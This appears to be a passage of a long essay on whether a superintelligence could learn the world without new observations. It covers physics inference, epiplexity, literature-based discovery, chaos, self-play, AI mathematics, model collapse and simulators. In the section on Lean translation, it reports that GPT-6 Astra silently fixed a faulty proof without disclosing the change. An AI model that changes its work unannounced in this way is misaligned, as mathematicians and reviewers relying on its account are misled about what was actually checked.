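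He is right about the apples, but he goes too far when he describes the laws of physics as the product of specialised experiments. Newton tested his law of gravity without Cavendish's apparatus. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so an inverse-square law predicts that it accelerates towards the Earth 3,600 times more slowly, at about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's orbit gives the same figure. Observing the Moon provided a measurement at a second distance without anyone having to build anything.

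Choosing between Newton and Einstein takes much finer measurements. The long axis of Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and 43 arcseconds of this turning per century, or about a hundredth of a degree, are unexplained by Newton's theory. (titotal gives 38, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's first estimate, from 1859.) General relativity adds about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, which accounts for the gap over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. Le Verrier found the anomaly in existing records, so astronomers had important evidence for general relativity 56 years before Einstein completed the theory. But that evidence came from telescopes, and no amount of webcam footage of an apple would have contained it.

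### Can a theory come before the evidence for it?

Some readers objected that titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default and asked what evidence could overturn it. Newton's theory and general relativity make almost identical predictions about a falling apple, so watching one fall doesn't favour Newton's. The choice depends on which theory is simpler, and general relativity may look simple to someone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write and is easier to simulate. One critic replied that being easy to simulate isn't the same as being simple, since a short equation can take enormous effort to solve.

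The disagreement between titotal and his critic narrowed. titotal accepted that general relativity was a natural step for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three frames of an apple wouldn't reveal that knowledge. His critic declined to defend the three-frame claim.

The video of the apple adds almost nothing to this argument, because frames that both theories predict don't change the odds between them. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, it is 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely both before and after the video. If it takes 100 fewer bits, it was already the more likely theory before the video.

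People also disagreed about how much a hypothesis has to explain. A program that reproduces the video must describe the camera, the apple and the Earth as well as the law of gravity, and those descriptions could be much longer than the law. One of Yudkowsky's defenders guessed that the whole program might fit in a few megabytes. The same person thought a gigabyte of video, about half a minute of uncompressed webcam footage, would plausibly be enough to find it, but nobody in the discussion had a way to check either guess.

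Other readers thought the light in the pictures would be more useful than the fall. Shadows and the bending of light in water droplets are clues to how light works, and the theory of light led Einstein to relativity. But an ordinary webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and nobody can recover a full spectrum from those.

titotal had also played a trick. His essay invited readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and then revealed that both were computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been explaining an artist's work. The shapes still came from somewhere, as one reader replied, since the artists had seen real apples and grass.

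I think the weaker reading of Yudkowsky's claim survives all this, and the stronger one doesn't.

Einstein built general relativity on the idea that a person in a closed box couldn't tell gravity from the acceleration of a spaceship. A superintelligence might well reach the same idea by watching an apple fall, but it couldn't learn from the apple that general relativity was true.

### Knowing the rules without playing the game

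Thane Ruthenis defends a more practical version of the argument in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. A rule of thumb identifies an action that tends to achieve a goal in a particular environment. According to Ruthenis, anyone who fully understands the environment and the goal can calculate the rule. On this view, practice helps only by revealing more about the environment, so someone who already knows how the environment works learns nothing more from practice.

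In noughts and crosses, for example, the board has eight winning lines. The centre square is on four of them, each corner is on three, and each remaining square is on two. A new player can therefore see that the centre is a good opening move before playing a game.

Critics replied that this assumes what is in dispute. People who stress experience usually mean that nobody knows how the environment works until they have tried things in it. Ruthenis concedes that people are rarely told the rules in advance outside games, and that trial and error is often the most efficient way to discover them. But the trials don't have to resemble the final task. Engineers could in principle get a rocket right on the first attempt if they had learned enough from small experiments on fuels, metals and airflow, though this would usually cost more than building prototypes.

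One critic gave the example of a worn pinball table. No photograph shows every dent and weak bumper, so even a superintelligence couldn't play that table expertly on its first try. But it wouldn't need thousands of games, because a few balls rolled across the surface from different directions, or a scan with good sensors, could supply most of the missing information. Ruthenis and the critic agree about this more than their tone suggests, since a scan is also a new observation. A better reasoner can replace a thousand careless trials with a few well-chosen ones, but it still needs some observations of the table itself.

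Ruthenis thinks the laws of physics are different, because they are simpler than a pinball table and leave traces in everything. As evidence, Ruthenis cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which found patterns in existing data that people had missed. AlphaFold is a good example of unused information but a weaker example of doing without experiments, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

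### What computation can add

Under the data processing inequality, nothing calculated from data alone can hold more information about an unknown fact than the data did. Suppose the fact is the last digit on a car's number plate and the data are a photograph so blurred that a 3 and an 8 produce identical pixels. No calculation on those pixels alone can tell a 3 from an 8. Software can turn the blur into a crisp 8, but the crispness comes from its assumptions about what digits look like. If the software also uses records of which cars drove past, those records count as data too.

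The inequality still allows information in the data to be hard to use. For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its two prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people have to do some work to find them. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the work is beyond any ordinary computer using known methods.

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, takes this difficulty into account. They look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of some data X while running within a time limit T. That means minimising:

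|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing power can find. The second is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

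The researchers tested the idea with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the rule. They trained a neural network to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the network soon learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, it made no progress. With rule 54, it kept improving with more computing power, because the rule produces shapes that move and collide in partly predictable ways. Equally short rules can therefore differ greatly in how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from running them.

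Another test hid part of the starting row from the network. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as it would if the network were trying every possible combination. Reasoning can sometimes recover missing information by elimination, but in a case like this each missing bit roughly doubles the work.

Even the order of the data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Both formats contain the same information. Predicting moves from a final position is harder, and the network that had to do it made worse predictions during training. But it later did just as well on chess puzzles and much better at judging which player was ahead. Working backwards seems to have taught it more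 about the board.

These results support Yudkowsky's view that people leave a lot of usable information in their data unused. They also show why counting the bits in a webcam image overstates how much can be learned from it. The researchers' networks could find no structure in more than 99% of the information in a collection of small pictures, mostly because the exact value of each pixel is unpredictable. Text contained far more learnable structure.

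Extra computing on a fixed dataset eventually stops revealing new structure. The researchers estimate that the most structure an observer can extract from D tokens of data grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where β describes how quickly a model's errors fall as it gets more data. Even unlimited computing on the same data doesn't raise this limit, but doubling the data raises it by about 62% if β is 0.3. The estimate assumes that patterns measured in existing models continue indefinitely. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, but that structure may not be relevant to a particular question.

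### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease by reading. The disease causes blood vessels in the fingers and toes to tighten in the cold. Swanson noticed reports that patients often had thick blood and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, often stuck together. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts, he also knew that an ingredient of fish oil reduces both problems. He concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

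Each step of Swanson's argument was already in print, but nobody had published the conclusion. He drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's, written by two groups of researchers who had taken no notice of each other. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the general method. If one body of literature links A to B and another links B to C, a researcher can propose a link between A and C. Swanson used the method again to connect magnesium with migraine.

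The conclusion still needed a test, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients randomly received either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which. The researchers had reported early results in 1988, and Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". He took this as support for his hypothesis, which is fair, although the trial was small and the wording is cautious.

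Swanson made the information in the articles usable by bringing it together, and this was enough to turn an idea that nobody had considered into one worth testing. In terms of the data processing inequality, he added no information about fish oil that the articles didn't already contain.

Doing this on a large scale is harder than the example suggests. Bekhuis mentions a medical vocabulary with more than a million concepts, which allows about 500 billion possible pairs. Most of the links that software can propose between them are trivial or false. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked possible links between two concepts by how many intermediate concepts connected them. It ranked fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine, so a laboratory that tested only the top hundred suggestions would have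 missed both.

Better processing of the same records helps. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before Swanson's discovery and trained a program to ignore unhelpful intermediate concepts. Together with a filter for concept type, the training moved fish oil from 128th to 45th under one ranking method. This gain came from computation alone, but the researchers knew which answer they hoped to see near the top.

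*EpiphaNet* describes Swanson finding the link by starting with Raynaud's, moving on to blood, and arriving at fish oil. But according to the paper on ranking, he didn't use that kind of open search. If he already suspected fish oil, he only had to check one idea, which is far easier than finding it among thousands. His success shows that the literature contained at least a few unnoticed discoveries, but not how many remain or what share of them would survive a trial.

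### Chaos and forecast horizons

Some predictions fail even when the reasoner has the right theory and makes no mistakes. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain how chaos causes this. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a tiny error in the starting measurements eventually ruins the forecast. Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson say that after about 10 days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and time of year.

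Suppose the initial error is δ, the error doubles every τ days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. After t days the error is δ × 2^(t/τ), so the forecast lasts for:

t = τ × log₂(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon therefore grows only as the logarithm of precision. If errors double every 2 days, measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. The gains would probably be smaller in the real atmosphere, because small disturbances tend to grow faster than large ones.

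Pinball becomes unpredictable much sooner. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round bumpers. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. No instrument can remove the limit entirely, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring both the ball's position and its speed with perfect precision.

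Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable. Anyone can look up how often it rains in Paris in April, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed, but they add that in some systems the averages themselves shift unpredictably. They suspect that chaos also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, though they say researchers haven't settled whether tiny uncertainties in the brain grow large enough to affect behaviour.

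It is less clear how much this would hold back a very capable AI. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that the limits are real but argues that an AI could still outsmart people. In an online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, a reader made the related point that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on unpredictable events. For example, a farmer who can't forecast next month's rain can still dig a reservoir.

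Where no such plan exists, the usual solution is to keep measuring and correcting. A pilot can't predict the turbulence ten minutes ahead, but can fly through it by responding to each gust. This works well, but it requires constant new observations.

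## Mathematics, games and simulators: learning without observing the world

A chess program can test a plan without observing the world, because the rules determine every legal move and the result of every finished game. It can therefore judge as many games as it has time to play. Mathematics is similar once mathematicians have agreed on the axioms. In both fields, a system can improve by repeatedly generating attempts, checking them, and training on the results.

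AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known example. Its neural network looks at a board position and produces two outputs: p, a probability for each legal move, and v, a forecast of the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first. Before each move, the program explores hundreds of continuations, using p to choose which to follow and v to judge where they lead. This search produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it comes from looking ahead. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, z. Leaving aside a small technical term, training adjusts the network to reduce:

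(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The sum is over the legal moves a. The first term brings the network's forecasts closer to real results. The second brings its initial move predictions closer to the output of the search, so the next search starts from better predictions and finds better moves.

If the network overrates a sacrifice, it will play the sacrifice, lose, and lower its forecast, so the loop corrects the network's mistakes. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

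A program that practices under the complete rules of a game can still miss important situations. KataGo, a Go program that learned by a similar method, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to look for KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of their games, mainly by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. The rules of Go implied the right response, but KataGo's practice had not covered it.

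### Problems that a model sets for itself

In mathematics, the program Lean can check whether a model's proof is correct, which provides feedback as the result of a game does in chess. But chess games keep producing new positions, whereas people have written a limited number of good mathematics problems. The problems also have to be of the right difficulty, because a model learns little from problems it always solves or always fails.

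*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by having one model both set problems and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to recover whichever part the system hides: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program. The model earns 1 point for a correct solution. For setting a problem, it earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts at that problem that succeed, or 0 if none do. Setting a problem that the model solves once in eight tries therefore earns 0.875, and setting one that it always solves earns nothing.

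The process began with a single program that returns its input. After training, a model with 7 billion weights scored higher on average on programming and mathematics tests than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Bigger models gained more from the training.

The paper describes this as reasoning with "zero data", which is true only of the second stage of training, because the model had already learned programming and mathematics from human text. Since every answer comes from running a program, the model can't generate a question about the untested drug.

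### How far AI has got in mathematics

AI systems still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems designed for top human experts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest set in Epoch's original benchmark, when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

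Those problems already had known answers. For a harder test, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, to choose 68 unsolved ones that he considered difficult and important. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model receives each problem as a statement in Lean and has 72 hours and $300 of computing to prove or disprove it, without internet access. A separate program then checks whether the proof establishes exactly that statement.

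GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. When Epoch gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, it solved five in total. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but most attempts failed, so the total cost was over $220,000. The failures were manageable because attempts were easy to check and nobody had to read the failed ones.

These scores probably understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean is a large task in itself. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The 18-page version could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked, so the Lean version had to include a proof of that theorem too.

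By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI earlier that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on a little over 9% of them.

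OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Any false result in the collection could similarly undermine results that depend on it. For example, a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

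About 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. He expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had earlier published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Experts rejected one attempt that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

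A Lean proof makes a result much easier to check. One of the most important manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but its claim takes nine lines in Lean and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read those nine lines and know that the theorem is true.

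However, Lean checks only what someone has translated into it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model corrected the error without saying so. Lean accepted the corrected version, but the written proof was still wrong.

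Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. For example, the written proof assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the theorem is secure, mathematicians could learn a mistake from the written version, and so could a model trained on it.

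The translated statement can also fail to capture the original question. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is part of another prize problem. But *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the official description of the problem excludes the weak sense of existence that OpenAI's model established. Lean can't settle that dispute, because people decide what must be proved before Lean checks the proof.

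Even with these reservations, verified mathematics partly addresses the worry about inherited mistakes, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on what people believe, unlike the judgments of the flat-Earth experts in Silver's thought experiment. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem, which researchers had long assumed was true. If the disproof holds, a model overturned an expert belief without any new observations.

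In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects some uses to appear once people understand the ideas behind the results, which is how mathematics has usually become useful.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using skills it already had. This can be consistent with a model answering hundreds of open questions, because improvements in reliability compound over the steps of a long proof. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will succeed about once in 194. The original model could already produce every step, but only the trained model would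 complete the proof in practice.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a wide mixture of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, an unusually long run. Afterwards the model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original had failed on every attempt, but on some mathematics tests the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank. The gains tended to be largest where the original model had been weakest, which suggests that the results of earlier experiments were partly due to using tasks that the models had already learned well.

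OpenAI's manuscripts can't settle the question because they show only what the finished model can do. But combining known methods can be enough to produce a new theorem, as it was for the earlier Erdős proof.

### What happens without a verifier

A model can also train on its own output without checking it, but this tends to lose information. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents has no way to recover the fact. Each generation of models loses more information, starting with the rarest.

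In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described "model collapse", in which models get worse when trained on text generated by earlier models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then repeatedly trained a new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell much less when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

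*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that developers don't usually throw away their old data. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error in a simple statistical model grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new output joins a growing collection that still includes the real data, the error stays below a fixed limit:

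1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of a model trained on the real data alone, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the collection. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Keeping real data therefore prevents collapse, but in this calculation the synthetic data don't improve the model.

Mixing synthetic data with real data may also do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, because the errors increase along with the real data.

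A verifier changes this by deciding which outputs the model learns from. If 6.5% of a model's solutions are correct, as in the Google DeepMind sweep through the Erdős problems, training on all of them would mostly teach mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is:

0.065 / (0.065 + 0.05 × 0.935) ≈ 58%

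If the checker accepts only 1% of incorrect attempts, the share of accepted attempts that are correct rises to about 87%, and a perfect proof checker raises it to 100%. So when most attempts fail, even a fairly good checker lets through many errors. This is a problem for every field that must rely on human graders or another model's opinion.

### What goes into a simulator

The Navier–Stokes result shows that a proof about equations doesn't necessarily establish a fact about the world. The proof describes a situation in which the equations break down, but mathematicians and physicists don't believe real water would behave that way, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, whereas real water consists of molecules.

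Engineers use the same equations in simulators, programs that calculate what would happen in an imagined situation. A simulator needs equations, measured values for quantities such as mass and friction, and a starting state. It can then generate any number of imagined experiences without further observation. Everything it generates follows from these inputs, as conclusions follow from premises.

Suppose a robot learns to slide a box exactly one metre across a floor. A box that leaves the robot's hand at speed v travels:

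d = v² / (2μg)

Here μ measures friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator sets μ at 0.4, the robot will learn to release the box at 2.8 metres per second. If the real value is 0.3, the box will travel 1.33 metres. Another million simulated attempts would make the robot more consistent, but it would still miss by 33 centimetres. Researchers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Errors can also arise when the equations leave something out, when the computer has to simplify them to finish in time, or when small inaccuracies in the starting state of a chaotic system grow.

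A larger search can widen the gap between a design's simulated score and its real quality. Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 equally good rocket designs, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring design will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million designs, it will look almost 5 points better, because a larger search is more likely to include a design with an unusually large error in its favor.

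One remedy is to vary the uncertain values during training. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in simulations that randomly changed the cube's size, the friction and many other properties. The real hand then solved the cube in about 60% of attempts from moderately difficult positions and 20% from the hardest ones. A robot that has practised with many levels of friction can push the box gently, see how far it slides and adjust. This works because the robot measures something in the real world, though the measurement takes very little effort.

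### Can simulation replace experience?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argues that simulation can't replace real-world data for most important problems. His essay in Understanding AI, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, responds to a reader who suggested simulating physics and training an AI inside the simulation, much as AlphaZero learned chess. Lee replies that a program that wins at chess on a computer has won the real game, whereas driving a simulated car is a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one.

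Lee's main example is Waymo, which in 2021 reported 20 million miles of driving on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still had trouble following directions from police officers. Simulating an officer accurately would mean simulating what the officer is thinking. Lee also points out that Waymo's simulator was good because the company could compare it with millions of miles of real driving.

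For some problems, nobody can collect such data beforehand. Lee imagines China's leaders asking an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The AI would need to know how many troops Taiwan has, whether its allies have secret weapons, and how the American public would react. It couldn't deduce any of this from the laws of physics, and China couldn't run practice invasions to find out.

Rockets seem more promising because their physics is well understood, but Lee thinks engineers are likely to leave the same mistakes out of a simulator that they overlook in a design. One of his examples is fuel sloshing in a tank and pushing the rocket off course. But a simulator that models the fuel as a moving liquid would show it sloshing even if no engineer had thought of the problem. His argument is stronger for a forgotten item on a launch checklist, because engineers can't work out from the laws of physics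 what the ground crew will forget.

Lee makes a good case that an accurate simulator needs real data, but simulation can also add greatly to that data. Waymo generated a thousand simulated miles for every mile on a real road. The company has begun carrying passengers on freeways since Lee wrote. How much real data a simulator needs remains an open question, and the answer varies by task.

The roboticist Sergey Levine raised a related problem in *Sporks of AGI*. Collecting data with real robots is expensive, so researchers often use substitutes such as simulations, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers. Levine thinks these can supplement real robot data but can't replace it. A substitute helps only with behaviour that also works on the real robot, and a powerful model can learn to distinguish substitute data from the real robot and treat them differently. Researchers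 can hide the differences from the model, but that also removes information it could have used.

One reader replied that a tennis player can build most of the necessary skill through drills and then switch to strong opponents, so the important question is how much real experience a learner needs. Another suspected that enough variety in the simulations would solve the problem, and wanted to see an experiment showing that better models gain less from simulated data. The tennis comparison seems fair, and Levine's argument doesn't rule out a robot that does nearly all its practice on substitutes.

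David Silver is relying much more heavily on simulation. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised $1.1 billion to build what he calls superlearners, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel and says systems that learn for themselves could keep learning without limit. He plans to place AI agents inside simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and work together. He gave WIRED few details about what the simulations would contain, and the article reports no results from them.

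Silver's own thought experiment raises a difficulty for this plan. If people who believed in a flat Earth wrote the simulator, its agents would explore a flat Earth, and no amount of trial and error inside it would reveal the mistake. Silver could reply that the agents would learn how to investigate the world, rather than facts about it, and could use that skill outside the simulator. This would work only if methods of learning carry over to the real world, where the agents would still have to make observations.

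### Simulators that learn from measurements

Researchers can train a neural network to predict what a system will do, instead of writing down equations. AlphaFold does this for proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. It learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures, many of which had taken months or years to measure. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from different species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Those comparisons rely on millions of genetic sequences that biologists had already recorded.

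AlphaFold also trained partly on its own output. Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, used an early version to predict about 350,000 further structures, kept the ones it was most confident about, and trained a new version on those together with the measured ones, which improved its accuracy. This is an example of how synthetic data can help when a developer filters it and keeps real measurements in the training set.

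Predicting how a living cell responds to a change has proved much harder. Several groups have trained large models on the gene activity of millions of cells, hoping to predict what happens when a researcher makes particular genes more active. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five such models and two other neural networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

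One test used experiments that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Seven neural networks trained on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest method they were compared with added the two single-gene effects. For example, if changing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and changing gene B raises it by 1, this method predicts that changing both will raise it by 3. It can't predict interactions between genes, yet all seven networks made larger errors.

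In another test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in their training data, and again none of the networks consistently beat a simple linear model. Pretraining on data from large collections of unaltered cells improved the linear model only slightly, while results from experiments that changed the genes in another type of cell improved it more.

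## Practical detail that written records leave out

People have done most jobs many times, but what they write about the work often doesn't show how they did it. In a memoir, a business negotiator may write that one side held firm until the other gave in, but will probably leave out the offers each side made and the moment when one negotiator noticed that the other was in a hurry. A model trained on the memoir can learn to write about negotiating without being shown how a negotiation unfolds.

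Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI companies are in this position for most jobs. He believes models get good at what they can practise, and that the available text mostly describes tasks, comments on them or gives advice about them, without recording the steps. His example is Dominion, a card game in which players build their decks as they play. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes convincingly about Dominion because people have published plenty of strategy advice, but Reed says it isn't a great player. It learned to produce advice that looks good, which is a different skill from winning. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

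Computer code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the program itself rather than a description of it, such as a surgeon's notes on an operation. When a programmer fixes a bug, the code-sharing site GitHub can store the program before and after the change, so a model that learns to predict the second version from the first is learning to make the fix. A computer can also run the program to check whether it works.

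Reed suggests imagining how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that the missing examples would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to produce, and he thinks most other jobs lack such examples today. Better sample efficiency wouldn't supply the missing data. Some of it, such as what customers will pay for a new product, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product.

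As evidence that models need practice, Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers. An engineer there typically spends a week building a task meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. If skills transferred easily from one task to another, companies wouldn't need to do this. Reed admits that skills learned through reinforcement learning may transfer better than he thinks, and that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

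Dominion is a weak example for Reed's larger argument because its rules are published, so a program could play itself millions of times, as AlphaZero did at chess. Negotiation has no fixed rules, but it leaves emails, recorded calls and successive contract drafts. Reed says more carefully that the data don't exist in a form AI companies can readily use. For many jobs, that could mean only that the records are private or, as with building spreadsheets, that a company would have to pay people to make them.

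### Bicycles and basement stairs

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the term to skills its author picked up over nearly three decades of work.

One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn brings the bicycle upright. At speed v, the radius of the turn that balances a lean of θ is:

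r = v² / (g tan θ)

A cyclist who leans 10 degrees at 5 metres per second has to turn with a radius of about 14 metres to stay balanced. Few cyclists know the formula for this, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off, because nobody can measure the lean and do the calculation in time. But a robot with a tilt sensor and a fast motor can use the formula directly. So a machine may be able to apply knowledge from a text even when people can't.

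Other details are easy to put into words, but people don't think to write them down. John Salvatier's *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2017) suggests this is because people don't know to look for a detail until they notice it, and once they are used to it, it seems too obvious to mention.

Salvatier learned this from building stairs with his father. Two boards run from the basement floor to the floor above, and the builder has to cut their ends at the correct angle. If the upper floor is 2.4 metres up and the stairs extend 3.2 metres across the basement, each board must be √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4 metres long, ignoring its thickness. Its slope is 2.4/3.2, so it rises at an angle of 36.9 degrees.

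That calculation assumes a straight board, but wood warps as it dries. If the board curves by 2 cm at its middle, each end is about 1.1 degrees off the calculated angle. On a board 29 cm wide, the vertical cut at the top would leave a gap of about 7 mm. Salvatier wanted to calculate the angle, but his father insisted on tracing it. Holding the board in place and drawing along the surface it meets produces a line that allows for the warp.

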